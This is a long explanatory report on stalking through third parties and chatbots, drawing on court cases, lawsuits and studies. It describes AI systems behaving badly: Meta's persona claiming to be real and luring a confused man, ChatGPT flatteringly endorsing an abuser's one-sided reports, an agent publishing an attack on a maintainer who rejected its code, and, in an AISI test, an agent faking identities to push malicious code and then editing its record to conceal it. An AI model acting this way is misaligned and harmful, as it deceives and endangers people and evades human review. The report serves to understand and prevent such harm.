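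Baugh showed his staff some of the executives' messages. He asked one group, which included junior analysts, to send disturbing deliveries to the house. Another group planned a series of increasingly hostile Twitter messages, ending with the publication of the couple's address. Brian Gilbert, a former police captain, drafted the messages, Stephanie Popp sent them from an invented account, and Baugh decided when to send them. Gilbert would then contact the Steiners and offer to help stop the harassment. The team hoped the couple would be grateful enough to help identify an anonymous critic of eBay.

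Many of the people who carried out the campaign did not know it existed. Delivery firms brought a funeral wreath, live insects and a book on surviving the death of a spouse. A sex-toy franchise phoned David Steiner about his supposed interest in the business. Neighbours received pornography addressed to him, which falsely suggested that he had ordered it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. v. eBay, Inc.*, the team also advertised yard sales, parties and sexual encounters at the couple's home, and eBay later admitted that the Craigslist posts had invited the public there for sex.

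Unlike the posts, the visits are not well documented. Baugh messaged colleagues that people had been approaching the house "for the past five nights", and Philip Cooke, one of the colleagues, replied "Hahaha". Baugh had reason to exaggerate his success, and the memorandum doesn't include a count of visitors.

The Steiners noticed that people were following them and called the police, who traced the surveillance to the team. During those three weeks the couple had stacked baking sheets against the back door so they would hear a break-in. They turned down friends' offers of a place to stay because they feared bringing the harassment with them. Nearly two years later they were still memorising the number plates of passing cars.

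All seven were convicted. Baugh received the longest sentence, 57 months, and three others went to prison for between 12 and 24 months, according to *Final Defendant in eBay Cyberstalking Case Sentenced* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts). Two served home confinement, and Gilbert received time served and a fine. eBay paid a $3 million criminal penalty, the most the law allowed. In July 2026 the Steiners settled their civil case for $48.7 million, including $2 million from the former chief executive, according to *eBay will pay nearly $50 million after employees reportedly sent a Massachusetts couple threats and grotesque deliveries* (Willingham, 2026).

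### What the visitors believed

Paul came for Maria's table, so he would presumably have left once she told him there wasn't one. A sexual invitation can be harder to correct because the harasser can prepare the visitor to disbelieve the target.

One of the first American cyberstalking prosecutions was of Gary Dellapenta, a former security guard in California. Posing online as a woman who had rejected him, he posted messages that gave her address and claimed she fantasised about rape. On at least six occasions men knocked at her door, sometimes in the middle of the night. He pleaded guilty in April 1999 to stalking and three counts of soliciting sexual assault, according to the U.S. Attorney General's *Cyberstalking* (1999), a report to the Vice President.

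Ten years later, Jebidiah Stipe used the same lie in Wyoming. He posed as his former girlfriend on Craigslist and advertised for a man to act out a "rape fantasy". Ty McDowell answered the ad and raped her. Stipe pleaded guilty to sexual assault, aggravated kidnapping and aggravated burglary and received 60 years in prison, according to CBS News' *Man Gets 60 Years in Craiglist Rape Case*. McDowell also pleaded guilty and received 60 years to life, according to the Associated Press' *Wyoming Supreme Court Rejects Internet Assault Appeal*.

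In these cases, and in Herrick's, the harasser faked the target's consent in advance. He also called the encounter a fantasy, which gave visitors a reason to ignore the target's refusal. The target could then object as any unwilling person would and still not be believed. Lynch's account of Sayer's messages contains no instruction to ignore a refusal. The messages presented Doe as eager, so a visitor who found her frightened had no ready explanation for her fear.

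Consent has to come from the person concerned, who can withdraw it at any time, including at the door. A visitor may therefore be unwittingly helping the impersonator when he sets out, but not after the target tells him to leave, because the earlier messages cannot override that refusal. I would not apply this too confidently to every visitor, since some of Herrick's visitors had read a detailed explanation of why he might object. But a man who argues and then goes home is very different from one who uses force.

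Wyoming gave similar sentences to the deceiver and to McDowell, the man who was deceived. The doctrine of innocent agency can't explain both convictions, because an innocent agent commits no crime. McDowell pleaded guilty, so no jury decided what he had believed, and his later appeal concerned only whether the judge had properly told him about his right to appeal.

### The work behind each visit

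An impersonator's first post can bring any number of replies, but a stranger who replies usually wants an answer before he travels across town. The Attorney General's 1999 report says a stalker who dupes other internet users makes only a "minimal" effort, which is true of writing the first post but less true of answering the replies.

| Case | False message | Known work after posting | Recorded response |
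|---|---|---|---|
| Dellapenta | The target fantasised about rape | None on record | Visits on at least six occasions |
| Stipe | The target wanted a "rape fantasy" | None on record | One man, who raped her |
| Sayer | The target was eager for sex with visitors | Chats with men while posing as her, and new profiles | Up to six men a night |
| Herrick's ex-boyfriend (alleged) | The target wanted rough sex and might resist | Direct messages with his location and directions | About 400 to more than 1,400 men |
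| eBay team | The couple were hosting sales, parties and sex | None on record | Callers over five nights, by Baugh's account |

The two impersonators who drew the most visitors are also the two known to have kept up conversations with strangers. Five cases are too few to show that the conversations caused the visits, and both campaigns lasted a long time, which could also explain the number of visitors. Still, it makes sense that a man is more likely to come if someone answers his questions.

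Herrick's complaint alleged that Grindr's location feature had directed men to him. At an earlier hearing, however, his lawyers agreed that Grindr did not have his location, because the app was no longer on his phone, and that the men had learned where he was from the ex-boyfriend's messages. If so, a person had to send that information again and again. At an assumed ten minutes of messaging for each of the 1,100 alleged responders, the total would be about 183 hours, or more than an hour a day for five months. Automated impersonation could matter because a chatbot could take over most of that work.

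Replying to strangers also creates evidence. The profiles and chats on Sayer's laptop connected him to the visitors far more directly than an anonymous advertisement could have.

Some harassers post repeatedly. The prosecutors in the eBay case cite *United States v. Ogden*, in which a man placed eight Craigslist ads over five weeks inviting men to a woman's home for sex. He argued that this was a single incident of stalking, but a court in South Dakota disagreed and increased his sentence for a pattern of activity.

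### How often stalkers act through others

Surveys show that stalkers often involve other people, but not how often they deceive strangers into visiting. *The Impact of Stalking and Its Predictors* (Storey, Pina and Williams, 2023) examined 258 cases reported to Britain's National Stalking Helpline in 2018. Stalkers contacted third parties in 104 cases (40.3 per cent) and made baseless complaints to cause trouble in 49 (19 per cent). Seven victims were investigated for stalking because their stalker had falsely accused them, and social services investigated six.

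The 40 per cent figure is for "third party contact", which could cover a stalker who pesters the victim's sister by phone as well as one who tricks a stranger into knocking on the victim's door. The sample also consists of people who sought help, whose cases may be more serious than average. But helpline staff recorded only what callers chose to mention, so they may have missed some contacts.

An American survey for 2019 produced a similar number, probably by coincidence, for a different behaviour. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, nearly 42 per cent of victims of traditional stalking (stalking without technology) said the offender had harassed their friends or family for information about the victim's whereabouts. Those friends and relatives were third parties, but the stalker wanted information from them and had not necessarily deceived them or sent them anywhere.

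Researchers also group stalking tactics in ways that hide this one. Women's Refuge's *Intimate Partner Stalking* (2019), from New Zealand, found too many tactics to list and grouped them by effect, such as intrusive contact, intimidation and "life sabotage". A stranger arriving for sex that the victim never offered could fit any of those categories, so counting the cases in each would not show how many stalkers had used this tactic.

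## What changed when a stalker used chatbots to impersonate his victim?

James Florence, an IT worker from Plymouth, Massachusetts, had been harassing women online for about 15 years before he used a chatbot to impersonate one of them. Many of his victims were friends or relatives. From 2008 to 2024 he used 62 accounts on nearly 30 platforms to pose as these women, spread fake nude images of them and publish their personal details, according to *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025). For one woman he also set up at least three chatbots, which could answer strangers in her name while he was doing something else.

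Federal agents searched his home in September 2024, and he stayed in custody from then on. In April 2025 he pleaded guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse images. Judge Richard Stearns sentenced him that July to nine years in prison, followed by ten years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and his lawyer for 57 months, according to the Plymouth Independent, a local news site.

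It is impossible to tell how much the chatbots added to the prison sentence, because they concerned only one of the seven victims in the charges and the heaviest charge was unrelated to them. That charge, over abuse images, carried up to 20 years, compared with up to five for each count of cyberstalking, according to *Man Who Cyberstalked More Than a Half Dozen Women* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025).

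### What the chatbots could tell strangers

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025) gives the fullest account of what Florence admitted. It calls the woman, a professor, Victim 1. Between about September 2023 and July 2024, Florence used her name, image and personal information to create the chatbots on two platforms.

According to an affidavit quoted in 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform to Dox and Harass*, the stalker gave the chatbots his victim's date of birth, home address, job, education, hobbies and usual style of dress. The affidavit also lists the names and jobs of her husband and a close friend, and the date of her mother's death, among the details he entered. This information allowed the chatbots to answer personal questions correctly, though a stranger would not need most of it to find her.

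All of this went into the character's description, so the model did not have to search for the victim's address if a stranger asked "Victim 1" where she lived. According to the statement of facts, the chatbot could give her real address and then add, "Why don't you come over?"

The word "could" matters because the affidavit bases this example on subscriber information for one of the chatbots and a conversation with a chatbot administrator, and does not cite a log of a chat in which it happened. The example is good evidence of how Florence had set up the chatbot, but it does not establish that any stranger received that answer. It is also unclear whether he wrote the invitation himself or the model produced it to suit the character.

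His purpose is much clearer. Prosecutors said he programmed the chatbots to have sexually explicit conversations with strangers and to tell them how to find or contact her. It is hard to think of an innocent reason to put a real woman's home address into a sexual chatbot that anyone could talk to.

### What he had already done by older means

By the time he made the chatbots, Florence had spent years publishing most of the same information himself.

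| What strangers could get | By older means | From the chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Her address | Posted online by February 2023, with a photo of her driving licence | Available on request |
| A sexual invitation in her name | A Craigslist advertisement in late 2017 | Could follow the address |
| Sexual material about her | Doctored nude images on forums and Reddit | Explicit conversation |
| Replies to their questions as "her" | None described | Produced automatically |

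He also used older methods extensively. 404 Media reported that he allegedly posted 128 images of her a total of 687 times in just over a year on one forum devoted to shaming women. Altogether, he used at least 30 accounts and 15 websites against her.

Even without a chatbot, those posts led strangers to email and text her. Some threatened to send the images to her coworkers or students unless she produced sexual pictures for them. By August 2024 she had received dozens of distressing messages and calls. In *Plymouth Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to a Decade Long Cyberstalking Campaign*, prosecutors at the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, attributed such messages to Florence's posts. Some of the senders may have found her through the chatbots, but no public evidence links any particular message to one.

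The statement of facts does not mention anyone coming to her home. Someone may still have come, but the case lacks the kind of evidence that made Sayer's so clear. The statement also gives no figures for how many people talked to the chatbots or asked for the address. The platforms may have had those figures in their logs, but Florence pleaded guilty, so prosecutors never had to prove them at trial.

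Florence's plea also left open whether each chatbot reply legally counted as his own act. Sayer typed his own messages to strangers, so they were clearly part of his course of conduct. A chatbot's reply is less direct, because the model composes it after the harasser has finished writing the character. Florence admitted to creating the chatbots, so no judge had to rule on the replies. Prosecutors probably would not have needed them anyway, because he had made so many posts himself.

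The chatbots clearly added the ability to hold a conversation. Unlike an advertisement that gives an address, they could answer a man who wanted to know whether the woman was serious. There is little evidence that this ability caused Victim 1 additional harm.

### Compared with a profile run by hand

A harasser who runs a fake profile by hand has to type every conversation himself. With a persona chatbot, he does nearly all the work at the start, when he writes the persona's description. If the description takes an hour to write and a typed conversation takes ten minutes, the chatbot would save time from the seventh stranger onwards. With as many strangers as Herrick alleged, it would save weeks of full-time typing. These numbers are only illustrative, since nothing is known about how busy Florence's chatbots were.

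A chatbot can also reply while the stalker is asleep or at work, and it can hold many more conversations at once than he can, so strangers get an answer while they are still interested.

Consistency is a more mixed advantage. The service supplies the same description each time, so the hundredth stranger can get the same address as the first. But a model tends to invent whatever the description leaves out, and it can't find out what is happening at the house. Sayer could choose the night of a visit and redirect the men when Doe moved, while a chatbot like the ones Florence made could do neither unless someone updated it. If the target moved away, the chatbot would keep giving out the old address, and strangers would meet whoever lived there next. That could put the new residents in danger, since an out-of-date address led to Andrew Finch's death in Wichita.

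Fake profiles can stay online after the person who made them is arrested. In February 2025, five months after Florence's arrest, a Twitter account he had created in another victim's name was still visible, and Twitter had refused a request to take it down. Many of his victims were still hearing from strangers when he was sentenced. Unlike an abandoned profile, which stops replying, an abandoned chatbot can keep inviting people over until the platform removes it. It isn't clear when the chatbots impersonating Victim 1 were taken down, so the case doesn't show whether this happened.

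Hand-run profiles give a harasser one large advantage because people believe them. Herrick's visitors thought they had been messaging a real man who wanted to meet them. Someone who opens a character on a persona site expects fiction and may assume that the address is fictional too. On CrushOn.ai, which hosted at least one of Florence's chatbots, conversations opened with a notice that "Everything AI says is made up!", according to the Mozilla Foundation's *crushon ai*. The notice was wrong about Victim 1's address, but it gave users a reason not to go there.

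This is probably the best reason to doubt that the chatbots sent many people to her home. But Florence had also posted her name, photographs and address elsewhere, so a curious user could have searched for the name and found out that the character was a real woman.

Impersonation can also frighten someone who never gets a visitor. Another of Florence's victims, a friend of almost 20 years, became nervous about going to the grocery store after learning of fake accounts in her name. She worried that someone there might think they had talked to her online. A chatbot could make that fear worse because the target wouldn't know what it had said in her name, and the harasser might not know either.

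### What the platforms allowed

CrushOn.ai advertised itself as a "no filter" service for sexual chat when Florence was using it. It promised sexual conversations "with no restrictions" in its FAQ and ran partly on a modified version of Llama, Meta's language model. It did ban real-life images, including those of people the user knew personally, so Florence appears to have broken that rule by giving the chatbots Victim 1's image. But the most dangerous thing he supplied was a line of text, and the rule that 404 Media quotes concerns images.

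CrushOn did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment, so it is unclear how long the chatbots had been running or whether anyone had complained about them. The company's written rules are a poor guide to what it permitted. When the Mozilla Foundation reviewed the service, it found characters on the first page whose descriptions suggested things that those rules prohibited.

JanitorAI, another service where users write characters, now has a much broader rule. Its *Harassment* policy, last edited in 2026, bans characters modelled on real private individuals, even if the creator changes the name slightly or adds a disclaimer that the character is fictional. Under the policy, a character can depict someone without looking like them. It also forbids sharing home addresses, contact details and workplace information without the person's explicit consent. A character like the one based on Victim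 1 would break several of these rules.

The policy makes an exception that lets users depict celebrities, but not streamers, influencers or sex workers, whom it treats as private people for this purpose. This makes some sense, since a person with a modest online following can be easy to find and may have no security. But the rule is hard to apply, because a moderator will recognise a film star but almost certainly not a professor from Massachusetts. Without a complaint, the description of a private woman may look like that of an invented one. A full street address would be a useful warning sign, though an invented character can have one too.

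Banning sexual content would not solve the problem either. In 2024 Character.AI, a larger persona service, let users create characters but prohibited sexual material. Such a rule might have stopped Florence's chatbots from having explicit conversations, but it would not, by itself, have stopped a non-sexual chatbot posing as Victim 1 from telling people where she lived and suggesting they visit.

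### Chatbots in other roles

Investigators found that the avatar of My AI, the built-in assistant on Florence's Snapchat account, closely resembled Victim 1 in one of her own photographs. There is no indication that this assistant talked to anyone except Florence.

A chatbot played a different role in the later case of Brett Dadig, who stalked 11 women in 2025 and pleaded guilty in March 2026. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1506* (2026), the charging documents reportedly described ChatGPT as his "therapist" and "best friend" and said that it had encouraged his behaviour. If the description is accurate, the chatbot influenced the harasser himself, whereas Florence used chatbots to influence strangers.

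A chatbot can also persuade someone to travel when there is no harasser. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) describes the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef from New Jersey. He had suffered a stroke in 2017 and had recently become confused and got lost near his home. In March 2025 he was exchanging Facebook messages with "Big sis Billie", a persona Meta had created.

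The chatbot told him it had romantic feelings for him and proposed meeting in person. He repeatedly asked whether it was real, and it assured him it was. When he asked where it lived, it gave him a New York address and a door code, and asked whether it should expect a kiss.

His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of going. His wife hid his phone, and his son called the police, who said they could not stop him. That evening he set off for the train with a suitcase, fell near a car park and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

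The family gave Reuters the transcript, so what this chatbot told someone is much better documented than what Florence's did. Meta declined to comment on the death. The fall was an accident. Wongbandue's confusion also made him unusually vulnerable, so his decision to go is weak evidence of how most users would respond. But he made the journey because the chatbot had invited him.

Wongbandue's case weakens the claim that people on a persona service know they are talking to software. His conversation began with a notice that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. "AI" remained in small type under the persona's name, near a blue tick that Meta uses to mark a profile as authentic. New York has passed a law requiring chatbots to disclose what they are at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. An opening notice was not enough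 for Wongbandue, particularly after the chatbot contradicted it.

The exchange also closely resembles the example in Florence's case. In both, a user asks a female persona where she lives and gets an address and an invitation. Billie's address was fictitious, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?*, but Florence had supplied Victim 1's real address. A persona chatbot may therefore produce such an invitation without anyone intending harm, and a harasser may need to add little more than a real person's name and address.

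Meta's internal standards, which ran to more than 200 pages, did not restrict its chatbots from claiming to be real or proposing to meet in person. After Reuters asked about the document, Meta removed passages that had allowed romantic conversations with children, but it kept those allowing false information and romantic role-play with adults. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Billie invited a Reuters reporter on a date, this time at a real place, a rooftop bar near Penn Station in Manhattan.

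## How can AI-written reports turn a target's family and employer into a means of harassment?

Unlike the men who came to the home of Sayer's victim, a target's family and employer know her, so a harasser who wants to hurt her through them needs an accusation they will take seriously. The tactic is old, and some stalkers in the British helpline study used it by making baseless complaints. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over ChatGPT, a woman alleges that her former boyfriend used the chatbot to make his accusations look like a psychologist's findings.

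### The allegations in Doe v. OpenAI

This Jane Doe, a different woman from the one in Sayer's case, lives in San Francisco, and the man is a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur. Her lawyers set out her account in Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 9 April. At that point she had no access to his ChatGPT logs, so she relied on reports he had sent her, his descriptions of his conversations with it, and emails he had copied her on between himself and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. She is therefore a good witness to what the reports contained, but not to how he got ChatGPT to write them. Everything below about the case is her allegation unless another source is named.

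After months of heavy ChatGPT use, the man came to believe that he had invented a cure for sleep apnoea. ChatGPT called it a "remarkable breakthrough" and treated helicopters near his home as a sign that someone was watching him. When Doe ended the relationship, he asked ChatGPT to analyse the breakup. It produced dozens of reports that portrayed him as sane and wronged, and her as the abuser. The reports described her attempts to get him help as "weaponized concern".

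One report included a "Final Integrity Score" of 96 per cent for him and 26 per cent for her. Another rated her on twelve dimensions, including "Truthfulness in Entry Contacts", and again listed a score of 26 per cent, with a D minus as the equivalent grade. Several listed a nonexistent citation style, "Symbolic + Clinical APA hybrid", apparently referring to the American Psychological Association.

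Doe told OpenAI that he had sent a report scoring her "31.2 out of 120" to her family, friends, business associates and managers, and to his entire family. That score is 26 per cent, so it probably came from the twelve-part report, with ten points for each part. Edelson PC says he also contacted clients and former employers, and that the people he contacted were in several states and countries. Besides sending the reports, he faked emails from her company address and disclosed private medical information.

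The dates are firmer than the claims about ChatGPT's behaviour, because many of them come from emails and messages that the complaint quotes.

| Date | Alleged event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Doe urges him to stop relying on ChatGPT and see a mental health professional |
| 28 August | OpenAI deactivates his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and rejects his appeal |
| 29 August | OpenAI restores his access and apologises |
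| About 31 August | He sends OpenAI's safety team a link to a report that names Doe, and the reply deals only with his missing subscription |
| 25 September | He sends Doe a screenshot that includes a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" |
| 13 November | Doe sends OpenAI a notice of abuse and asks for a permanent ban |
| 14 November | OpenAI's support desk calls her report "extremely serious and troubling", and she hears nothing more |
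| 30 December to 6 January 2026 | He leaves threatening voicemails and texts her, "Who is going to kill you?" |
| January 2026 | Police arrest him |

The August deactivation is weak evidence that OpenAI knew about Doe, since the flag concerned weapons. The email from around 31 August is better evidence because the linked report gave her full name.

Edelson PC writes in its complaint that the "Violence list expansion" conversation was already in the account when an OpenAI employee reviewed and restored the account. But its evidence is a screenshot taken nearly four weeks later, and elsewhere in the complaint the firm cites the conversation's title to show that matters got worse after the account was restored. The conversation may have been older than the screenshot, but confirming that would require the logs.

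The man faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial. It dismissed the charges on 8 April 2026 because the state had taken too long to move him from jail to a mental health facility, according to Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application* (2026). The arrest supports Doe's view that he was dangerous, but it doesn't confirm her allegations about the reports.

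OpenAI said it was reviewing her filing and had suspended the relevant accounts, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). A judge then ordered OpenAI to give the chat logs to Doe's lawyers by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The lawyers may since have learned much more than the complaint contains.

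### Did he deceive the model, or did it just agree with him?

Unlike Daniel, who lied when he advertised Maria's table, Doe's former boyfriend seems to have believed what he typed, so he may not have deceived ChatGPT in the ordinary sense. He described one of the reports to OpenAI as "AI scientific research", which suggests he thought it was genuine.

ChatGPT could not check whether Doe had lied to him, and he may not have mentioned who would read the reports. To that extent, its part in the harassment could have been unwitting. But the conversation alone was enough to show that the account came from one side of a breakup, and that nothing in it could measure a woman's truthfulness to a tenth of a point. The invented method is the clearest falsehood in the reports, and would be false even if every accusation against Doe were true.

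ChatGPT may also have received direct evidence of abuse. Doe alleges that when he swore at her, ChatGPT described his words as a "strategic move designed to sever emotional ties" and protect them both. If that is accurate, its response excused his insults.

Later, on 31 December, he allegedly had ChatGPT encode a sentence stating that Doe had disappeared and that he had "no evidence she was alive today". He sent it to her and her relatives and told them to have an AI system decode it. Her lawyers call it a death threat, which is reasonable given that he had left a voicemail the day before about someone putting her "6 feet under". Read alone, the sentence could pass for a worried message about a missing person, so "unwitting" might fit ChatGPT's role here, depending on what else he had told it.

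Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or go along with their beliefs even when they are wrong, is also different from following a user's instructions. Doe's lawyers blame ChatGPT for describing its analysis as work at a "$3,000/hr" level and for labelling it "Strict Mode", but both phrases sound like things a user might type into a prompt. The user could also have requested the scores, or deleted warnings before he sent the reports out. The logs should show whether he did any of this and which model wrote each report. Doe attributes the reports to GPT-4o but has not been able to check.

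The complaint's best evidence of sycophancy is an email he wrote in July 2025. He said ChatGPT "used to tell me I was metabolically broken", but now accepted his findings and scored him "a level 10 in sanity". He credited this change to "thousands of hours of consistent, reproducible input". By his own account, the model disagreed with him at first and he kept going until it agreed, which he took as proof that he was right.

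A simpler explanation is that a chatbot bases its reply on the text it has been given, including its own earlier answers and, on services with a memory feature, details from past conversations. Once it has called Doe manipulative, it can treat that as established in later answers. Doe is not there to object, so the reports can grow longer and more certain without any new evidence.

OpenAI had already acknowledged a problem of this kind in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that it called "overly flattering or agreeable". The campaign began around that month, according to Doe's notice, so the withdrawn update probably can't account for most of the reports. In August, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could become "less reliable in long interactions", which better fits how he used ChatGPT.

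Her lawyers also cite *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, a 2026 paper in which Chandra and colleagues argue that an agreeable chatbot could mislead even a perfectly rational user. If so, companies could not solve the problem just by identifying users who are mentally ill.

### How chatbots respond to an abuser's account

For *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch tested six chatbots in December 2025, sending 1,600 prompts to each. Each prompt asked for a short message in which an abuser justifies his conduct, such as tracking a woman or threatening her online. The scenarios were fictional, and the prompts made her objection clear by including her discomfort, refusal or attempts to defend herself.

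Four of the six models, made by Mistral, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, refused fewer than 1 per cent of the prompts. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused most of them. The researchers then ran 300 pairs of prompts that differed only in the term used for the victim, such as "my wife" or "a stranger". Calling the victim a partner made ChatGPT 4.4 times as likely to write the message, and Claude 10.8 times as likely.

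Lyu and colleagues deliberately chose more of the prompts that had already got past the models, which suits a comparison within pairs but means those ratios don't show how often abusers would succeed. They also counted an answer as a failure if the model added a warning and then complied. In the main test, Claude failed 3.4 per cent of the time by that standard, but only 0.7 per cent if answers with warnings aren't counted as failures.

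When the researchers told a model that its answer was harmful, it acknowledged this within the conversation. In new conversations, however, 96 to 100 per cent of the prompts that had worked before worked again. Commercial chatbots don't normally learn from a single user's criticism, so an abuser can start a new conversation and try again even after a chatbot has apologised.

The study shows that several chatbots would write an abuser's excuses without being deceived. It tells us less about sycophancy, because a model can write a bad argument on request without endorsing it, as it might for a character in a novel. Doe alleges something closer to a judgment by the model itself. The study's messages were also written for the victim rather than her manager, and its paired test used labels for current partners, whereas Doe was an ex.

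Harrison Dupré reports in *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her* that Futurism, a technology news site, had identified at least ten other cases in which a chatbot fed a user's fixation on another person. They ended in domestic abuse, harassment or stalking. These cases show that Doe's allegation is not unique, but ten cases among hundreds of millions of chatbot users can't show how common such cases are.

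### Why a relative or manager might believe a report

Suppose Daniel writes to Maria's manager and calls Maria a liar. The manager can see that Daniel is angry and will probably discount what he writes. If a chatbot turns the same complaint into a report with headings, definitions and twelve scores, the manager can no longer see the anger, but the report is still biased because it depends entirely on what Daniel told the chatbot.

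Scores add to this effect because readers can take a number as a sign that someone has measured something. A reader may ask who thinks "she is dishonest" but assume that "31.2 out of 120" came from a test. In Doe's case, two reports gave her the same score of 26 per cent, which could look like one assessment confirming another, although both were based on the same man's side of the story.

Length used to be a rough sign of effort, too. Few people would spend a week writing a detailed psychological assessment of an ex, so a reader might assume that a professional had helped. A chatbot can produce one in minutes. Doe told OpenAI that the scale of the campaign would have been "impossible without automated tools". That may be an overstatement, since Florence allegedly made 687 posts of one woman's images on a single forum, but writing dozens of long reports by hand would take a lot of work.

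Recipients also have good reason to be suspicious. A man who gives himself 96 per cent and his former girlfriend 26 clearly has a stake in the result, and he looks more obsessed with each report he sends. A psychologist would immediately notice the invented citation style. The complaint doesn't describe how any recipient reacted, so it may be that none of them believed the reports.

The reports could hurt Doe even if their readers don't believe them. A manager who thinks a report is nonsense still has to decide whether to raise it with her, and a client can quietly take their business elsewhere without deciding whether the report is true. Her relatives may phone her in alarm. She then has to discuss her breakup and her mental health with people who would otherwise never have asked, and she can't be sure who else has read the report.

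Experiments have found that text written by language models can change people's attitudes (Matz and colleagues, 2024; Bai and colleagues, 2025; both cited by Lyu and colleagues). But persuading people in general is different from convincing a woman's sister that the woman is an abuser, because the sister has known her for decades and can call her to ask.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

An AI agent's attack on a programmer in February 2026 provides a little evidence about readers. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts, rejected a contribution from an agent called MJ Rathbun because the project had reserved that task for human beginners. Willison (2026) recorded at the time that the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

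Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had linked directly to the agent's post instead of his reply or the original discussion. His count is informal, he was the target, and people who comment online are not typical readers. Still, the recipients of the reports about Doe also got the accusation without her answer.

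He doesn't think those commenters were foolish. The post was well written, and checking every claim in it would have taken far more work than reading it. In a passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026), he hoped that a person who found the post by searching for his name would ask him about it or look up the original discussion. He was less sure that another AI agent would do either. If Maria applied for a job and the employer looked her up with an AI tool, it might summarise Daniel's accusations without anyone asking her about them.

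Soon after the attack on Shambaugh, the news site Ars Technica published an article about it that attributed to him quotations he had never written. The site later admitted that AI had fabricated them. The quotations did not accuse him of anything, but they put more false material about him on the public record.

The agent's operator then came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent asked about replies, the operator had usually given instructions like "you respond, dont ask me". A file describing the agent's personality contained the phrase "scientific programming God" and the instruction "Don’t stand down", but also an instruction not to "be an asshole". It contained no instruction to attack anyone.

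Shambaugh puts the odds that the agent acted on its own at 75 per cent. The agent had worked continuously for 59 hours and wrote long posts faster than a person could have, which supports this view. But nobody can verify the operator's story, and the operator left the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh gives 20 per cent to the operator having directed or approved the attack, and 5 per cent to a human posing as an AI. By his estimate, then, there is a one in four chance that this was deliberate harassment by a person. If the agent did act on its own, no person intended the harassment, and the grievance came from the rejection of the agent's own code rather than from a user's one-sided story that the model agreed with.

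### Fake supporters in a security test

A July 2026 test produced another case of deception that nobody had requested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given AI agents a cybersecurity challenge with access to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

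The reports about Doe made one man's opinion look like an independent assessment. The fake accounts similarly made one agent look like several people who wanted the code approved. But the maintainer was an obstacle to the task, and as far as the report shows, no one wanted to frighten or humiliate them.

The conditions were unusual because AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and, in some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. In 10 of the 122 runs, the agent took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. AISI could not tell how far the agent understood that the people were real.

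Nobody had told the agent to deceive people or to avoid manipulating them. The mistake in the instructions only partly explains the behaviour, because in some runs the agent acted this way even when it had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended. The institute had too few events to say how likely such behaviour would be outside a test.

The attack failed because a human maintainer caught the malicious code and refused to approve it, even though many people seemed to want it approved. Doe's manager had nothing comparable to inspect, only a score for Doe's character and a list of accusations about a relationship the manager had not witnessed.

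## Can AI be used to send police to an innocent person, and can dispatchers tell?

In February 2023 a male caller who sounded panicked told police in Dubuque, Iowa, that he had placed explosives in Hempstead High School. The school locked down, and officers searched it but found nothing. A police spokesman later confirmed to Vice, a news site, that the calls about the school had used "an automated or synthesized voice". Vice traced them to a swatter who called himself Torswats.

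### Torswats and Alan Filion

Torswats sold swatting through the messaging app Telegram. He charged $75 to close a school and $50 for a raid in which police would handcuff the victim and search the house. In the Dubuque case, prosecutors charged a 16-year-old boy with ordering the threats.

At least 35 recordings of calls appeared on the Telegram channel, and all but two seemed to use a synthetic voice. The numbers in the file names went up to 170, so there may have been many more calls. Vice could not tell what had produced the voice, and *Incident 524* in the AI Incident Database also lists the tool as unidentified. Computers could read text aloud long before the current generation of AI, so the calls are good evidence that computer-generated voices have been used for swatting, but weaker evidence that AI has.

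In *United States of America v. Alan W. Filion* (2024), the U.S. Department of Justice later listed "Torswats" as an alias of Alan Filion, the serial swatter from California. He was 16 when he made most of his calls, according to the department's *California Teenager Pleads Guilty in Florida to Making Hundreds of ‘Swatting’ Calls*. In November 2024 he pleaded guilty to four counts of making interstate threats, each with a maximum of five years in prison. The counts concerned a high school in Washington state, a historically Black college and a religious institution in Florida, and a call to police in Texas. In the Texas call he posed as a senior federal officer, gave the officer's home address and claimed to have killed the officer's mother.

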